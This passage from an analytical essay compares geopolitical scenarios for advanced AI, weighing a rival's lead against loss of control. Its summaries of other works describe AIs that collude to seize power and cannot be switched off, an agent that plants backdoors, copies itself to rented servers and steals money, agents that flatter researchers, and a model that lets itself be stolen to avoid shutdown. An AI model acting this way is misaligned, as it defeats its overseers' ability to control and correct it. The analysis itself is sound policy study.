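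Aschenbrenner connects AI safety to the rivalry with China through security. He argues in *IV. The Project* that a lead of months could decide a war, and he warns in *The Free World Must Prevail* that China is still in the running. Yet he thought the leading AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that they were practically giving them away. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) within 12 to 24 months. Careful American safety work does little good if someone else can run a stolen model without the same care. A company with a secure lead can give up some of it to be more cautious, and Aschenbrenner writes in one section heading that a healthy lead "will be decisive for safety".

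Aschenbrenner recommends a government AGI project. He argues that private companies cannot build superintelligence safely, because their security is weak and competition leads them to set caution aside. He intends the project to prevent both theft by adversaries and loss of control.

Aschenbrenner also treats misalignment as a major risk. In the chapter summaries that BMann Consulting reposted, he calls controlling AI much smarter than humans an unsolved but solvable problem, and says failure "could easily be catastrophic". Hanania, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, places him about midway between people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who want to build it as fast as possible. Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy and a national project would stand even if alignment turned out to be easy. If China dropped out, he would still fear a rapid intelligence explosion but would have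 much less reason to hurry towards one. China is therefore the central threat in his argument, though by a smaller margin than rival states are in later works of this kind.

The leak was predicted to happen by mid-2026. In May of that year, Anthropic said Chinese companies were keeping up by smuggling chips, renting data centres and copying American models through their ordinary outputs. None of these methods requires a spy inside an AI company, so locking down the labs would not have stopped them. A successful theft might still have happened and stayed secret.

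### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that Anthropic released its paper during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. The paper is mostly about compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Anthropic attributes most past capability gains to using more of it. More compute also leads to better algorithms, because researchers find them by running experiments, and AI systems do a growing share of that research. A country with more chips should therefore pull further ahead over time.

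The best chips come from the United States and its allies. Chinese manufacturers lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, according to another estimate.

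Despite this, Anthropic puts the best American models only "at least several months" ahead. It blames two workarounds. The first is that Chinese companies get American chips illegally or use them remotely in data centres abroad, since US export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. In one smuggling case, prosecutors accused three people of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The second is that Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on those answers, which Anthropic calls distillation attacks. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 such accounts.

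Anthropic thinks that closing both routes could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months. If these workarounds explain most of China's success, the gap should widen considerably once they are gone. It will widen less if Chinese researchers have mainly learned to do more with fewer chips. Anthropic acknowledges their innovations but thinks these cannot make up for the shortage, and it cites Chinese executives who name compute as a chief constraint. Their statements are good evidence that chips matter, but they don't show that the lead would be one or two years, and the paper gives no calculation for that figure.

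In the first scenario, American policymakers close the loopholes. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so China has nothing comparable to the new 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. The American lead attracts allies and talented researchers, who help extend it, and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

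In the second scenario, the loopholes stay open and Washington loosens its chip controls. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but China uses them more effectively across its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers get into more infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Because American chips meet part of China's domestic demand, China can export its own older chips. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, running models that are cheap and good enough.

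In the second scenario, China remains a few months behind America, although Anthropic says in the paper's introduction that China might overtake it. Anthropic reports roughly the same gap for 2026, so the bad future is largely the present situation continued, with much stronger AI. Anthropic counts near-parity as a failure because it thinks a country with slightly weaker models can win by adopting them faster.

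In both scenarios, the AI models stay under their owners' control, and nobody has to decide whether to trust them. Safety appears as a reason for wanting a lead, because a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate, while a large lead would improve the prospects for safety talks with China. Whether leads have these effects is an empirical question.

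Anthropic's figures on Chinese safety practices mostly concern misuse. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. A US government centre tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies often release models openly, which lets users remove any safeguards. Misuse is a real danger, but the comparison does not show that American companies are better at preventing loss of control, because an AI could refuse every malicious request and still be scheming, as Agent-4 might in *AI 2027*.

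Anthropic's recommendations also follow from the rivalry. It wants tighter rules and more money for enforcement to stop smuggling, the use of foreign data centres and the sale of chipmaking equipment. It suggests that Congress make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and that the government help American companies share information about them. It also wants the government to promote American AI abroad so that Chinese systems don't become the default there.

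None of these measures tests or restrains an American model. The first scenario offers democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but American companies release much more capable models in 2028 and the scenario doesn't show anyone slowing down. (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace later in 2026.) A rival's lead is the central threat by all three questions. If China were not competing, policymakers in these scenarios would have no choice to make, whereas removing misalignment would change nothing.

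### Loss of control as one of five mechanisms

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives loss of control a more definite place. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is a former national security official from the Obama administration. The report makes no judgement about whether AGI will emerge, and examines what would follow if it were imminent or already here. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, incorrectly writes that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable.

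Stokes expects less from AGI than Aschenbrenner does. A state that built it would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and the AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. That might not always work. Stokes also doubts that AGI is as central to Chinese policy as it is to Silicon Valley.

The report proposes five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries. It could raise economic growth, consolidate influence over the world's information, create new military capabilities, cause large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and have downstream political effects. Misalignment and loss of control fit this framework awkwardly. An accident could weaken the country responsible for it, but a severe one would harm both countries, and the balance of power between them would hardly matter.

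The report's timeline has a similar limitation. It has four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is close to achieving it, one has it, and both have it. An AGI that has escaped control belongs to neither state, so none of the phases covers it. CNAS does warn that the phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival, which would be a problem for any policy of acting just before a rival succeeds.

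The executive summary lists nine recommendations without assigning them to mechanisms, but their purposes are fairly clear from the wording. Several have little to do with the fourth mechanism. Balancing near-term and long-term investments in AI is a way to compete under uncertainty. Keeping American resources and technology out of China's AI development is meant to hold a rival back. Limiting the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offering other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy are mostly about influence abroad. Programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society might help people through an upheaval, but they would not keep an AI from escaping control or stop one that had.

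Two recommendations could help with misalignment, though both would also be useful to a government that cared only about China. The first is to set up diplomatic channels with allies and China and put AGI on the agenda. Stokes sees an opening for this because the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to arrange further talks. The second is to track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds in frontier systems, which could show that a system had become capable enough to be dangerous, but not what goals it had.

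The two most aggressive recommendations relate to loss of control in a more complicated way. One is to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins quotes the report on physical infiltration and cyberattacks, which according to the report might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and on bombing data centres with conventional munitions. Intervention might incidentally stop a misaligned Chinese system, but it would not stop an American one, and it could start a war.

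The other recommendation is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. This could make loss of control more likely, because the United States would be hurrying to run a system it had not trained, and a misaligned AI might let itself be stolen. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 variant, Agent-4 avoids being shut down by letting Chinese hackers steal it.

None of the nine is devoted to keeping an American AGI under control. Misalignment is a side risk in the report, which treats it as a serious possibility but gives it little influence on what Washington should do.

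In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel is more doubtful about the diplomacy. He agrees that AI agents pose serious loss-of-control problems, but calls America's focus on catastrophic risks in its talks with China counterproductive. He thinks this focus leaves China free to offer other countries a more positive vision of AI, and gives ground to China's approach to safety, which he considers more dangerous. Drexel and Stokes both put the rivalry first, but they disagree about diplomacy, the measure in the CNAS report that would do most to address misalignment.

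### Eight worlds in *Foreign Affairs*

How much a lead is worth depends partly on how quickly others can copy it, which *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) treats as an open question. Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a Yale law student who has built AI systems for the government. *Foreign Affairs* published their essay in January 2026, and Kritik Bakış (2026) republished it in February.

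They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning limited and much better at some things than others. They also ask whether catching up with a breakthrough will be hard or easy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or planning to imitate. Two possible answers to each of the three questions give eight worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Washington's main task |
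|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead that worries other countries |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare for AI-enabled threats from many sources |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead well |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain a long contest in innovation and adoption |
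| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Entrench a comfortable lead and spread the benefits |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems faster than Chinese ones |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default abroad |

Loss of control comes up in some of the worlds, mostly those with superintelligence, but whether people can control the AI is not one of the three axes. In World One, the two governments share an interest in preventing loss of control, and a mutual restraint agreement is plausible but fragile because each side could gain by breaking it. In World Four, the United States might use its short lead to put safeguards in place. In World Five, which has no superintelligence, Sullivan and Feldman would shift attention from loss of control to misuse.

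They suggest that the matrix might gain a new axis, from beneficial to dangerous superintelligence, if superintelligence came within reach. Adding it now would split each of the first four worlds in two, giving 12 worlds in all, and would change some of the advice. The advice for World One is extraordinary mobilisation, perhaps a new Manhattan Project, which is much harder to defend if what it builds is dangerous. Waiting until superintelligence is close to add the axis seems a mistake, because this question should be settled before the project starts.

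In World Two, no rival is near the frontier, so the United States could use its lead to slow down by itself until safety caught up. Anthropic's first scenario describes a similar lead but never mentions this use of it.

In the matrix's terms, Anthropic's paper describes a world in which catching up is fairly easy, and its argument depends on its claim that policy can make it hard. Sullivan and Feldman agree that export controls can have some effect. But they think chip controls would become essentially useless in World Three if China had its own alternative to American chips, and would still delay China somewhat if it were catching up through distillation or theft. They advise governments to choose the world they think most likely, then check that their policies would also hold up in the worst ones.

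### Jeffrey Ding's objections

In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, accuses Anthropic of treating its assumptions as dogma. He starts with the timeline for AGI. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the later paper is about 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says he has heard throughout that time that AGI is two years away.

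The change of date is weaker evidence than he suggests. Anthropic expects transformative AI to "have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with arrival in 2027, and a one-year delay in the forecast is little reason to plan for a timeline of decades.

Ding's argument about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, is stronger because it doesn't depend on when anyone invents AGI. Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they took far longer. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. He notes that Anthropic's claim rests on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, and thinks people have exaggerated how much AI has changed drones there.

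Anthropic's second scenario requires China to adopt AI faster than America, which Ding also doubts. China has large cloud computing companies, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. If that pattern holds for AI, a Chinese model a few months behind America's would give China less power than it does in the scenario.

The length of the contest affects whether chip controls do more good than harm. In a two-year contest, it hardly matters if the controls encourage China to develop its own advanced chips. In a contest of ten years or more, China could succeed in developing them, and suppliers could reorganise so that future controls have less effect. Ding's estimate is closer to the longer contest.

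His other main complaint is that Anthropic offers only two futures. He argues that China could keep pace in AI without entrenching repression around the world, just as the internet failed to bring democracy to China, Russia or Iran. This argument is only partly convincing, because Anthropic worries about AI replacing the people who enforce a dictator's orders, which the internet never did. He also thinks it is unrealistic to divide the world between American and Chinese AI products. Perplexity, an American company, lets subscribers use the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

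A reader commented on the post that Ding does not take seriously the prospect of AI improving massively in a short time and, apart from one sentence, dismisses self-improving AI. Ding concedes that AI might differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development and spread. But he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a product. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to reorganise their work around supervising it. He expects whole economies and armies to find that kind of reorganisation much harder.

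The reply still has some merit, because sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of redesigning factories and training workers, which electricity could not. How much time this saves probably varies by field. Software can spread very quickly. Anthropic reports that with access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But an army that wants new drones still has to build and test them and train people to use them. A Chinese lead could therefore matter within months in cyberattacks but take years to change the military balance elsewhere.

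Slow diffusion of AI would also weaken the case for putting a rival first more than it would weaken the case for putting misalignment first. A lead doesn't give a state much power until its ministries, companies and armed forces adopt AI, but a misaligned system can start influencing its successors as soon as one AI company relies on it for research.

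## Scenario sets that list loss of control as one danger among several

Some authors publish several futures and decline to name a central threat. Their best argument is that nobody can yet rank the dangers reliably, so governments should prepare for each of them. Suppose two advisers agree that China has a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead, and that this would be about as bad as losing control of AI. One puts the chance of losing control at 3% and the other at 30%, so they rank the threats in opposite orders. Neither event has happened, so there is no track record to show who is right. A government that follows the wrong adviser may plan for one crisis and be unprepared when the other occurs.

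Planners also tend to dismiss what they find strange. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned in a book on Pearl Harbor that people confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, who wrote *AI National Security Scenarios* after the Canadian workshop, think governments would be irresponsible to have no plan if there were even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years.

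### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues at RAND reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. They chose scenarios for their impact, including unlikely ones with extreme consequences.

The scenarios are grouped mainly by how centralised AGI development is. In four of them several actors race closely, and in the other four one actor leads. Interviewees regularly raised centralisation, and many thought a world with few AGI systems might be easier to govern than one with many. Governments can also influence how centralised development is. Export controls keep large clusters of chips in few hands, while stolen or openly published models spread AGI more widely. The scenarios are also grouped by whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries or weakens both, or whether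 its development halts.

| Scenario | Development | Outcome | Plot | Turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | Strengthens the US | Several countries build AGI, but America and its allies adopt it faster and restrict rivals' access to chips | Who leads |
| Cold War 2 | Several actors | Strengthens adversaries | America and China reach rough parity and arm against each other | Who leads |
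| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | Weakens both | AGI becomes cheap, and states struggle to cope with the companies, criminals and radicals who use it | Proliferation |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | Halt | A serious AI incident leads to a treaty, which both powers evade | AI malfunction |
| The New '90s | One leader | Strengthens the US | American companies and their government get more than a year ahead, and Washington decides who shares the benefits | Who leads |
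| Authoritarian Advantage | One leader | Strengthens China | AGI suits authoritarian rule, and China's influence spreads while unrest weakens America | Who leads |
| The AGI Coup | One leader | Weakens both | AGIs work together to take power from people | Loss of control |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One leader | Halt | China fears falling behind for good and threatens Taiwan, which could start a war | Who leads |

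In "The AGI Coup", companies rush superhuman AI into chip design and software engineering, and armed forces rely on it for increasingly critical tasks. Anyone more cautious falls behind. Because developers worked in haste, their safeguards are inadequate, and the AGIs begin to coordinate and pursue goals of their own. The AGIs become so essential that people who notice the misbehaviour cannot switch them off. Humanity survives, but a coalition under AGI control becomes the dominant geopolitical power.

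Pavel and colleagues set out four assumptions behind this plot: capable AIs can acquire goals that conflict with humanity's interests, oversight and technical safeguards fail to stop them, AIs can collude, and colluding AIs can overthrow governments. The evidence is weaker for the later assumptions. They cite experiments in which AI systems learned unintended goals to support the first, and early research suggesting that language models might be capable of collusion to support the third. They propose no mechanism for the overthrow of governments, explaining that they want to bring the possibility to mind and are not trying to identify how a coup might happen. People might also hand over authority voluntarily, they add, because AGI runs things more efficiently.

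"The Corked Bottle" begins with an AI incident, such as a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and opens their data centres to international monitors. America and China both sign but secretly continue development at a slower pace. Inspection is patchy, so each watches the other for unexplained scientific breakthroughs or jumps in economic growth. The scenario appears under "halt", although development never fully stops. It is also hard to code, because an AI malfunction creates the decisive choice but rivalry between the two countries might destroy the treaty.

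"Authoritarian Advantage" is the only one of the eight scenarios in which China clearly comes out ahead. It leads in using AGI across its economy and society. The government uses AI to watch dissidents, replaces low-skilled workers with robots, and offers surveillance technology and infrastructure to countries in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. America suffers from disinformation, unemployment and unrest, and its protectionist policies slow growth and strain its alliances.

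Pavel and colleagues suggest that AGI could also solve an old problem for dictators, whose subordinates tell them what they want to hear. An AGI adviser would be "inherently loyal and presumably truthful". This assumption is surprising, because AGI's reliability is in doubt elsewhere in the same set, and in the next scenario, "The AGI Coup", AGIs are neither loyal nor truthful.

In "Cold War 2", AGI remains too expensive for anyone but large companies and states to build, and America and China end up with roughly equal systems. AI-controlled drones, submarines and cyberweapons make an accidental war over Taiwan or the South China Sea more likely, and the two countries trust each other too little to cooperate much on safety. The scenario counts as a gain for adversaries because America loses its lead, much as Anthropic treats near-parity as a failure. The team suggests more openness about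 AGI development and unofficial talks between experts, which could reduce the risk from both accidental war and misaligned systems.

By this coding, five scenarios center on who leads and one on loss of control, or two if "The Corked Bottle" is counted. But two of the five end well for America, and in "Mushroom Cloud Computing" the danger comes from an American lead.

### Five problems without a ranking

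In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published the five hard problems that Mitre also presented to the Senate. Like the five mechanisms in the CNAS report, these are categories and don't describe a sequence of events. Two concern the balance of power between states: AGI might produce a wonder weapon, or it might shift the balance more slowly by changing economies and armed forces. The other three are that AGI could help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction, that "artificial entities with agency" could emerge, and that the pursuit of AGI could itself cause instability.

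"Artificial entities with agency", one of Mitre and Predd's five problems, covers AI that behaves as an independent actor in world affairs. The extreme case is a misaligned system that escapes its operators' control. The category also includes a gradual loss of human agency as people come to depend on systems they do not understand, so it is broader than the takeover in "The AGI Coup". Mitre and Predd test strategies against all five problems because a strategy that makes progress on one can leave another unaddressed or make it worse.

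Predd and Matan Chorev, also of RAND, developed the case for preparation in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that July, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. They argue that national security leaders rarely get to choose which crises they face, so the government should plan for an AI crisis now, without waiting for experts to agree on how fast AI will develop or what it will do. This is a good reason to make contingency plans for unlikely events. It is less helpful for deciding how much to spend on each, since every danger on the list has a worst case.

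RAND researchers Pavel, Ke and colleagues had set the ranking of threats aside even earlier. In *AI and Geopolitics* (2023), they wrote that governments would need new regulatory frameworks whether or not AI poses an existential risk. They are probably right, but what those frameworks should contain depends a good deal on whether AI does pose that risk. Whether rivals could agree on them may depend on it too, as Root's model of the race suggests.

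### A Canadian list of six dangers

Authors outside the United States have less reason to treat American leadership as a good outcome. *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a workshop held in Ottawa in March 2025 with about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list six dangers: attacks by people who misuse AI, the decline of countries that adopt it too slowly, the displacement of people from decisions in countries that adopt it too much, war between AI superpowers, global tyranny by whoever controls the AI, and an existential threat from rogue superintelligence. Their list does not mention China, and they consider both American and Chinese versions of the tyranny.

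Cass-Beggs and da Mota build their scenarios from three variables: how fast capabilities grow, how many actors are at the frontier, and whether people can control the AI. These produce 30 combinations, from which they chose five that raise new or neglected problems for national security. Sullivan and Feldman left control out of their eight worlds, but here it helps define every scenario.

In "AI Stall", capabilities barely improve by 2030, but misuse grows as AI spreads. In "Precarious Precipice", AI is just short of AGI, and countries fear both falling behind and depending too much on AI. In "Hypercompetition", several companies or states control superintelligence and might go to war. In "Hyperpower", only one company or state controls it and might become a tyrant. In "Rogue Superintelligence", nobody controls it.

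People mostly control the AI in four of the five scenarios, but the authors call human control of superintelligence "highly unlikely", at least if superintelligence arrives soon. They include "Hypercompetition" and "Hyperpower" because some companies and policymakers are aiming for controllable superintelligence, and they think somebody should consider what would follow.

Their recommendations match the six dangers almost one for one, from defences against biological attacks to arms control between the leading AI powers. To prevent rogue superintelligence, they recommend the most drastic measure, a worldwide ban on developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. The ban would also rule out "Hypercompetition" and "Hyperpower" while it lasted, since both require superintelligence. If a rogue system appeared anyway, governments might have to destroy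 its data centre or, if it had escaped, shut down the internet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider prevention far safer.

They disagree sharply with authors who want democracies to win the race, arguing that even citizens of established democracies may be safer from tyranny if an international body controls the most powerful AI. Rival military powers inside that body could threaten to retaliate if one of them tried to seize the system, whereas a country's own courts and legislature might be unable to stop a leader who had both superintelligence and the army.

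### Europe's dependence on American AI

The five scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI* differ in how quickly AI automates its own research and in whether one actor dominates. Each scenario has two endings, and the endings that hurt Europe most directly often have little to do with China.

In "Big AI", export controls have left Chinese companies more than a year behind by early 2027, and five American companies dominate. In its "Silicon blackmail" ending, the US President bars cloud providers from hosting large training runs for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and claims that the order applies abroad. The European Commission responds with surprise audits and steeper penalties, and two of the American companies suspend their European operations. The other three lobby for weaker rules and hint that they will leave too. When the Commission refuses, American companies begin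 pausing operations across the EU, and Europe scrambles to keep essential digital services running.

The AI in this story works well enough, and an ally's companies cause the damage. In the other ending, a European company called NimbusAI builds competitive models, so Europe can withstand losing one American supplier. In the "Arms race" scenario, Washington similarly threatens to withdraw American AI products after the Commission President confirms that a secret US project exists. In these scenarios, the US has the kind of advantage over Europe that American authors fear China will gain over the US.

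"Diplomacy" treats the choice between the two main threats as a political argument. An American AI agent, Nova, hides backdoors in its developer's systems while helping to secure them. Months later, a user presses it to make fast profits from cryptocurrency. It finds a backdoor, copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, mostly through scams, before the authorities shut it down. Governments then become much more willing to cooperate. In 2029 another American company, EthosAI, calls for a ban on models above a certain capability level, including ones that companies use only internally, because people could lose control during training.

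Some of the President's advisers now see AI itself as the greatest threat to American security, while others still think it is China. Washington and Beijing agree to restrict the public release of stronger models while continuing to develop them internally. This mainly protects against misuse, including by terrorists, which neither group of advisers had considered the greatest threat. The agreement is fairly easy to verify, but it doesn't limit the internal training that worried EthosAI. In the worse ending, it also keeps outside researchers from studying the systems they are trying to align.

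Loss of control is also the main danger in "Take-off", where AI agents speed up their own development and learn to tell researchers what they want to hear. In its bad ending, the agents have only pretended to serve humanity. "Plateau" has no AGI, and in its bad ending criminals use open-weight models for a wave of cyberattacks.

### Forty scenarios of losing control

Many descriptions of loss of control are too vague to plan with. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works in November 2025, including RAND's eight scenarios and CFG's set. They counted a passage as a scenario if it explained how an outcome came about, through a story or a detailed argument. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control from laws and expert reports. Only 12 of these had an outcome specific enough for the team to estimate its economic cost.

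Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction, including the race ending of *AI 2027*. The other eight are disasters that people could eventually contain: two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, and one case each of war, cybercrime, economic disruption and manipulation. The cost estimates are necessarily crude. The team puts the cybercrime at about $3 billion and extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate. It also uses a single dollar figure to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A short, very destructive event and a milder, longer one could therefore appear at the same point on its chart.

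We cannot tell from the count whether loss of control deserves more attention than a rival's lead, because Stix and colleagues chose works partly for covering AI capabilities that might undermine human control and did not count scenarios about rival states. But the drop from 40 scenarios to 12 matters for anyone who wants governments to prepare for every danger. RAND's "AGI Coup" leaves out how the coup happens, while "Mushroom Cloud Computing" has a named island, a known chip supply chain and a historical parallel in Pearl Harbor. These details would make it much easier for an official to write a plan for the war than for the coup.

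### Whether a list hides a ranking

Critics can object that a list is in effect a ranking if most of its scenarios and recommendations concern one threat. The table classifies each future or problem by its main danger. The "Who leads" category includes wars over the lead and the abuse of power by whoever wins.

| Set | Total | Loss of control | Who leads | Other | Central threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
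| Pavel and colleagues' scenarios | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2: proliferation, AI malfunction | Who leads |
| Mitre and Predd's problems | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2: amateur weapons makers, instability | None |
| *AI National Security Scenarios* | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2: misuse, problems of adoption | Loss of control |
| CFG's scenarios | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2: misuse, dependence on American companies | None |

The objection is strongest against RAND's eight scenarios, though the count alone is weak evidence for it. A contest between states can end in many ways that call for different policies, so it may need more scenarios than an AI takeover does. The count also depends on how the team sorts its scenarios. Pavel and colleagues showed their interviewees an earlier set, sorted by whether people managed to govern AGI. It had two successes and three failures: AGI becomes dominant, one country or alliance seizes control of it, or non-state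 actors use it to create chaos. Loss of control was one of those five scenarios and one of the three bad ones. When the team sorted by which countries gain power, loss of control became one of eight.

Three of RAND's five scenarios about who leads assume that AI does what its owners want. The coalition of democracies makes its AI reliable, America succeeds at alignment in "The New '90s", and China's AIs are loyal. If alignment failed, any of the three could turn into something like "The AGI Coup". RAND acknowledges that alignment "underlies all scenarios", so it matters more than a count of one scenario in eight suggests.

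RAND's conclusions are better evidence that it ranks the dangers. The team says it offers no specific policy recommendations, but it ends with three implications for policymakers. The first is to invest in American leadership in AI, which it calls a foundation for "multiple favorable scenarios". That argument is close to circular, because the favourable scenarios are the ones in which America leads. Alliances come second, and safety and alignment protocols come third, even though the team thinks the protocols "may be necessary regardless of the geopolitical path taken". A team that could not rank the dangers would presumably start with the measure that helps on every path.

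Loss of control is the central threat in the Canadian set, even though only one of the five scenarios is about it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that anyone could control the superintelligence in two of the others, and their most far-reaching recommendation is to prevent the development of superintelligence. They also give the other dangers serious attention.

CFG's set comes closest to ranking no threat above the others. If dependence on American companies counted as a question of who leads, the set would have two scenarios on each of the main threats. None of CFG's five takeaways for policymakers singles out China, but one is about losing control of AI and another is about concentrated power, to which CFG considers the EU especially exposed.

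Governments that start from a balanced list still have to rank the dangers, because some preparations conflict. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China turns to force because of America's growing lead and American chip restrictions, so RAND's first piece of advice makes one of its own scenarios more likely. Canada's officials have to weigh adopting AI too slowly against depending on it too much. In CFG's set, open-weight models give Europeans an alternative to American suppliers in one future and help ransomware gangs in another. A European minister deciding whether to pay for such models has to judge which of those futures is worse.

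## The view that the race itself is the danger

Some authors avoid ranking the two threats by arguing that both have the same cause. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a government whose rival is close to building superintelligence. The government's survival is in danger whether the rival loses control of its AI or keeps control of a powerful one. It therefore has a reason to stop the rival's project without first working out which would happen.

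The rival can reason the same way, so both have reason to hurry. Hurrying leaves less time to test AI systems, which makes loss of control more likely. It also makes each government more suspicious of the other. *Who's Driving?* (2025), by Robin Young, argues that this competition could cause a catastrophe before anyone builds AGI, for instance through preemptive strikes, in which case it would hardly matter whether researchers could have aligned the AGI. Young compares the danger to nuclear research, which supposedly caused near-catastrophic conflicts long before anyone deployed a bomb. The comparison is weak, because the worst nuclear crises came after Hiroshima. A better precedent is the Allied sabotage of a Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water to Germany's nuclear programme.

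People who disagree about most other things can accept this argument. Someone who expects alignment to be easy may still think China would attack American data centres rather than accept permanent inferiority. Someone who doesn't mind China leading may still worry that a rushed Chinese project would lose control of its AI. But authors who blame the race disagree about what to do. Some want governments to threaten each other's AI projects, others want them to protect their own, and at least one thinks the race should go faster.

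### Is speed the problem?

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) give opposing answers. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers in this collection.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that competition makes developers less careful about safety. By 2025, companies typically allowed a few days to a few weeks for outside testing of a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage concedes that better safety processes explain part of the change, but better processes should also have led companies to fix more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o because it flattered its users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies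 that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

Brundage expects armed forces to come under similar pressure. One possible result is a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another and do great damage before anyone can intervene. The term is an analogy to the stock market's flash crash of 2010.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the main danger is that governments don't know what AI capabilities their rivals have. They can count missiles, but much AI progress is hidden in code and private data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps would shorten the uncertain period by developing AGI quickly, with enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress. She argues that AGI could then help prevent wars, for example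 by forecasting how a blockade might escalate.

Kreps's proposal needs both speed and openness, but a close race gives each side more reason to keep secrets. She acknowledges that a country could end up at a disadvantage if it is open while its rival hides. Her Cold War example also weakens her argument. The crises over Korea and Cuba came after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so the arrival of the technology did not end the uncertainty.

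Much of the disagreement comes from different timelines. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. On that timeline, a faster transition might well be safer than two decades of suspicion. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since they wrote has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. If AGI is that near, speeding up would remove little uncertainty, and the lost testing time would matter more.

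### Why two worried governments might still race

Governments may keep racing even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Abraham and colleagues use their model to work out when this would be rational. Two countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one develops AGI. That country's payoff is A, and the other's is B, the value of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

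The example below is illustrative and uses invented values: A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3.

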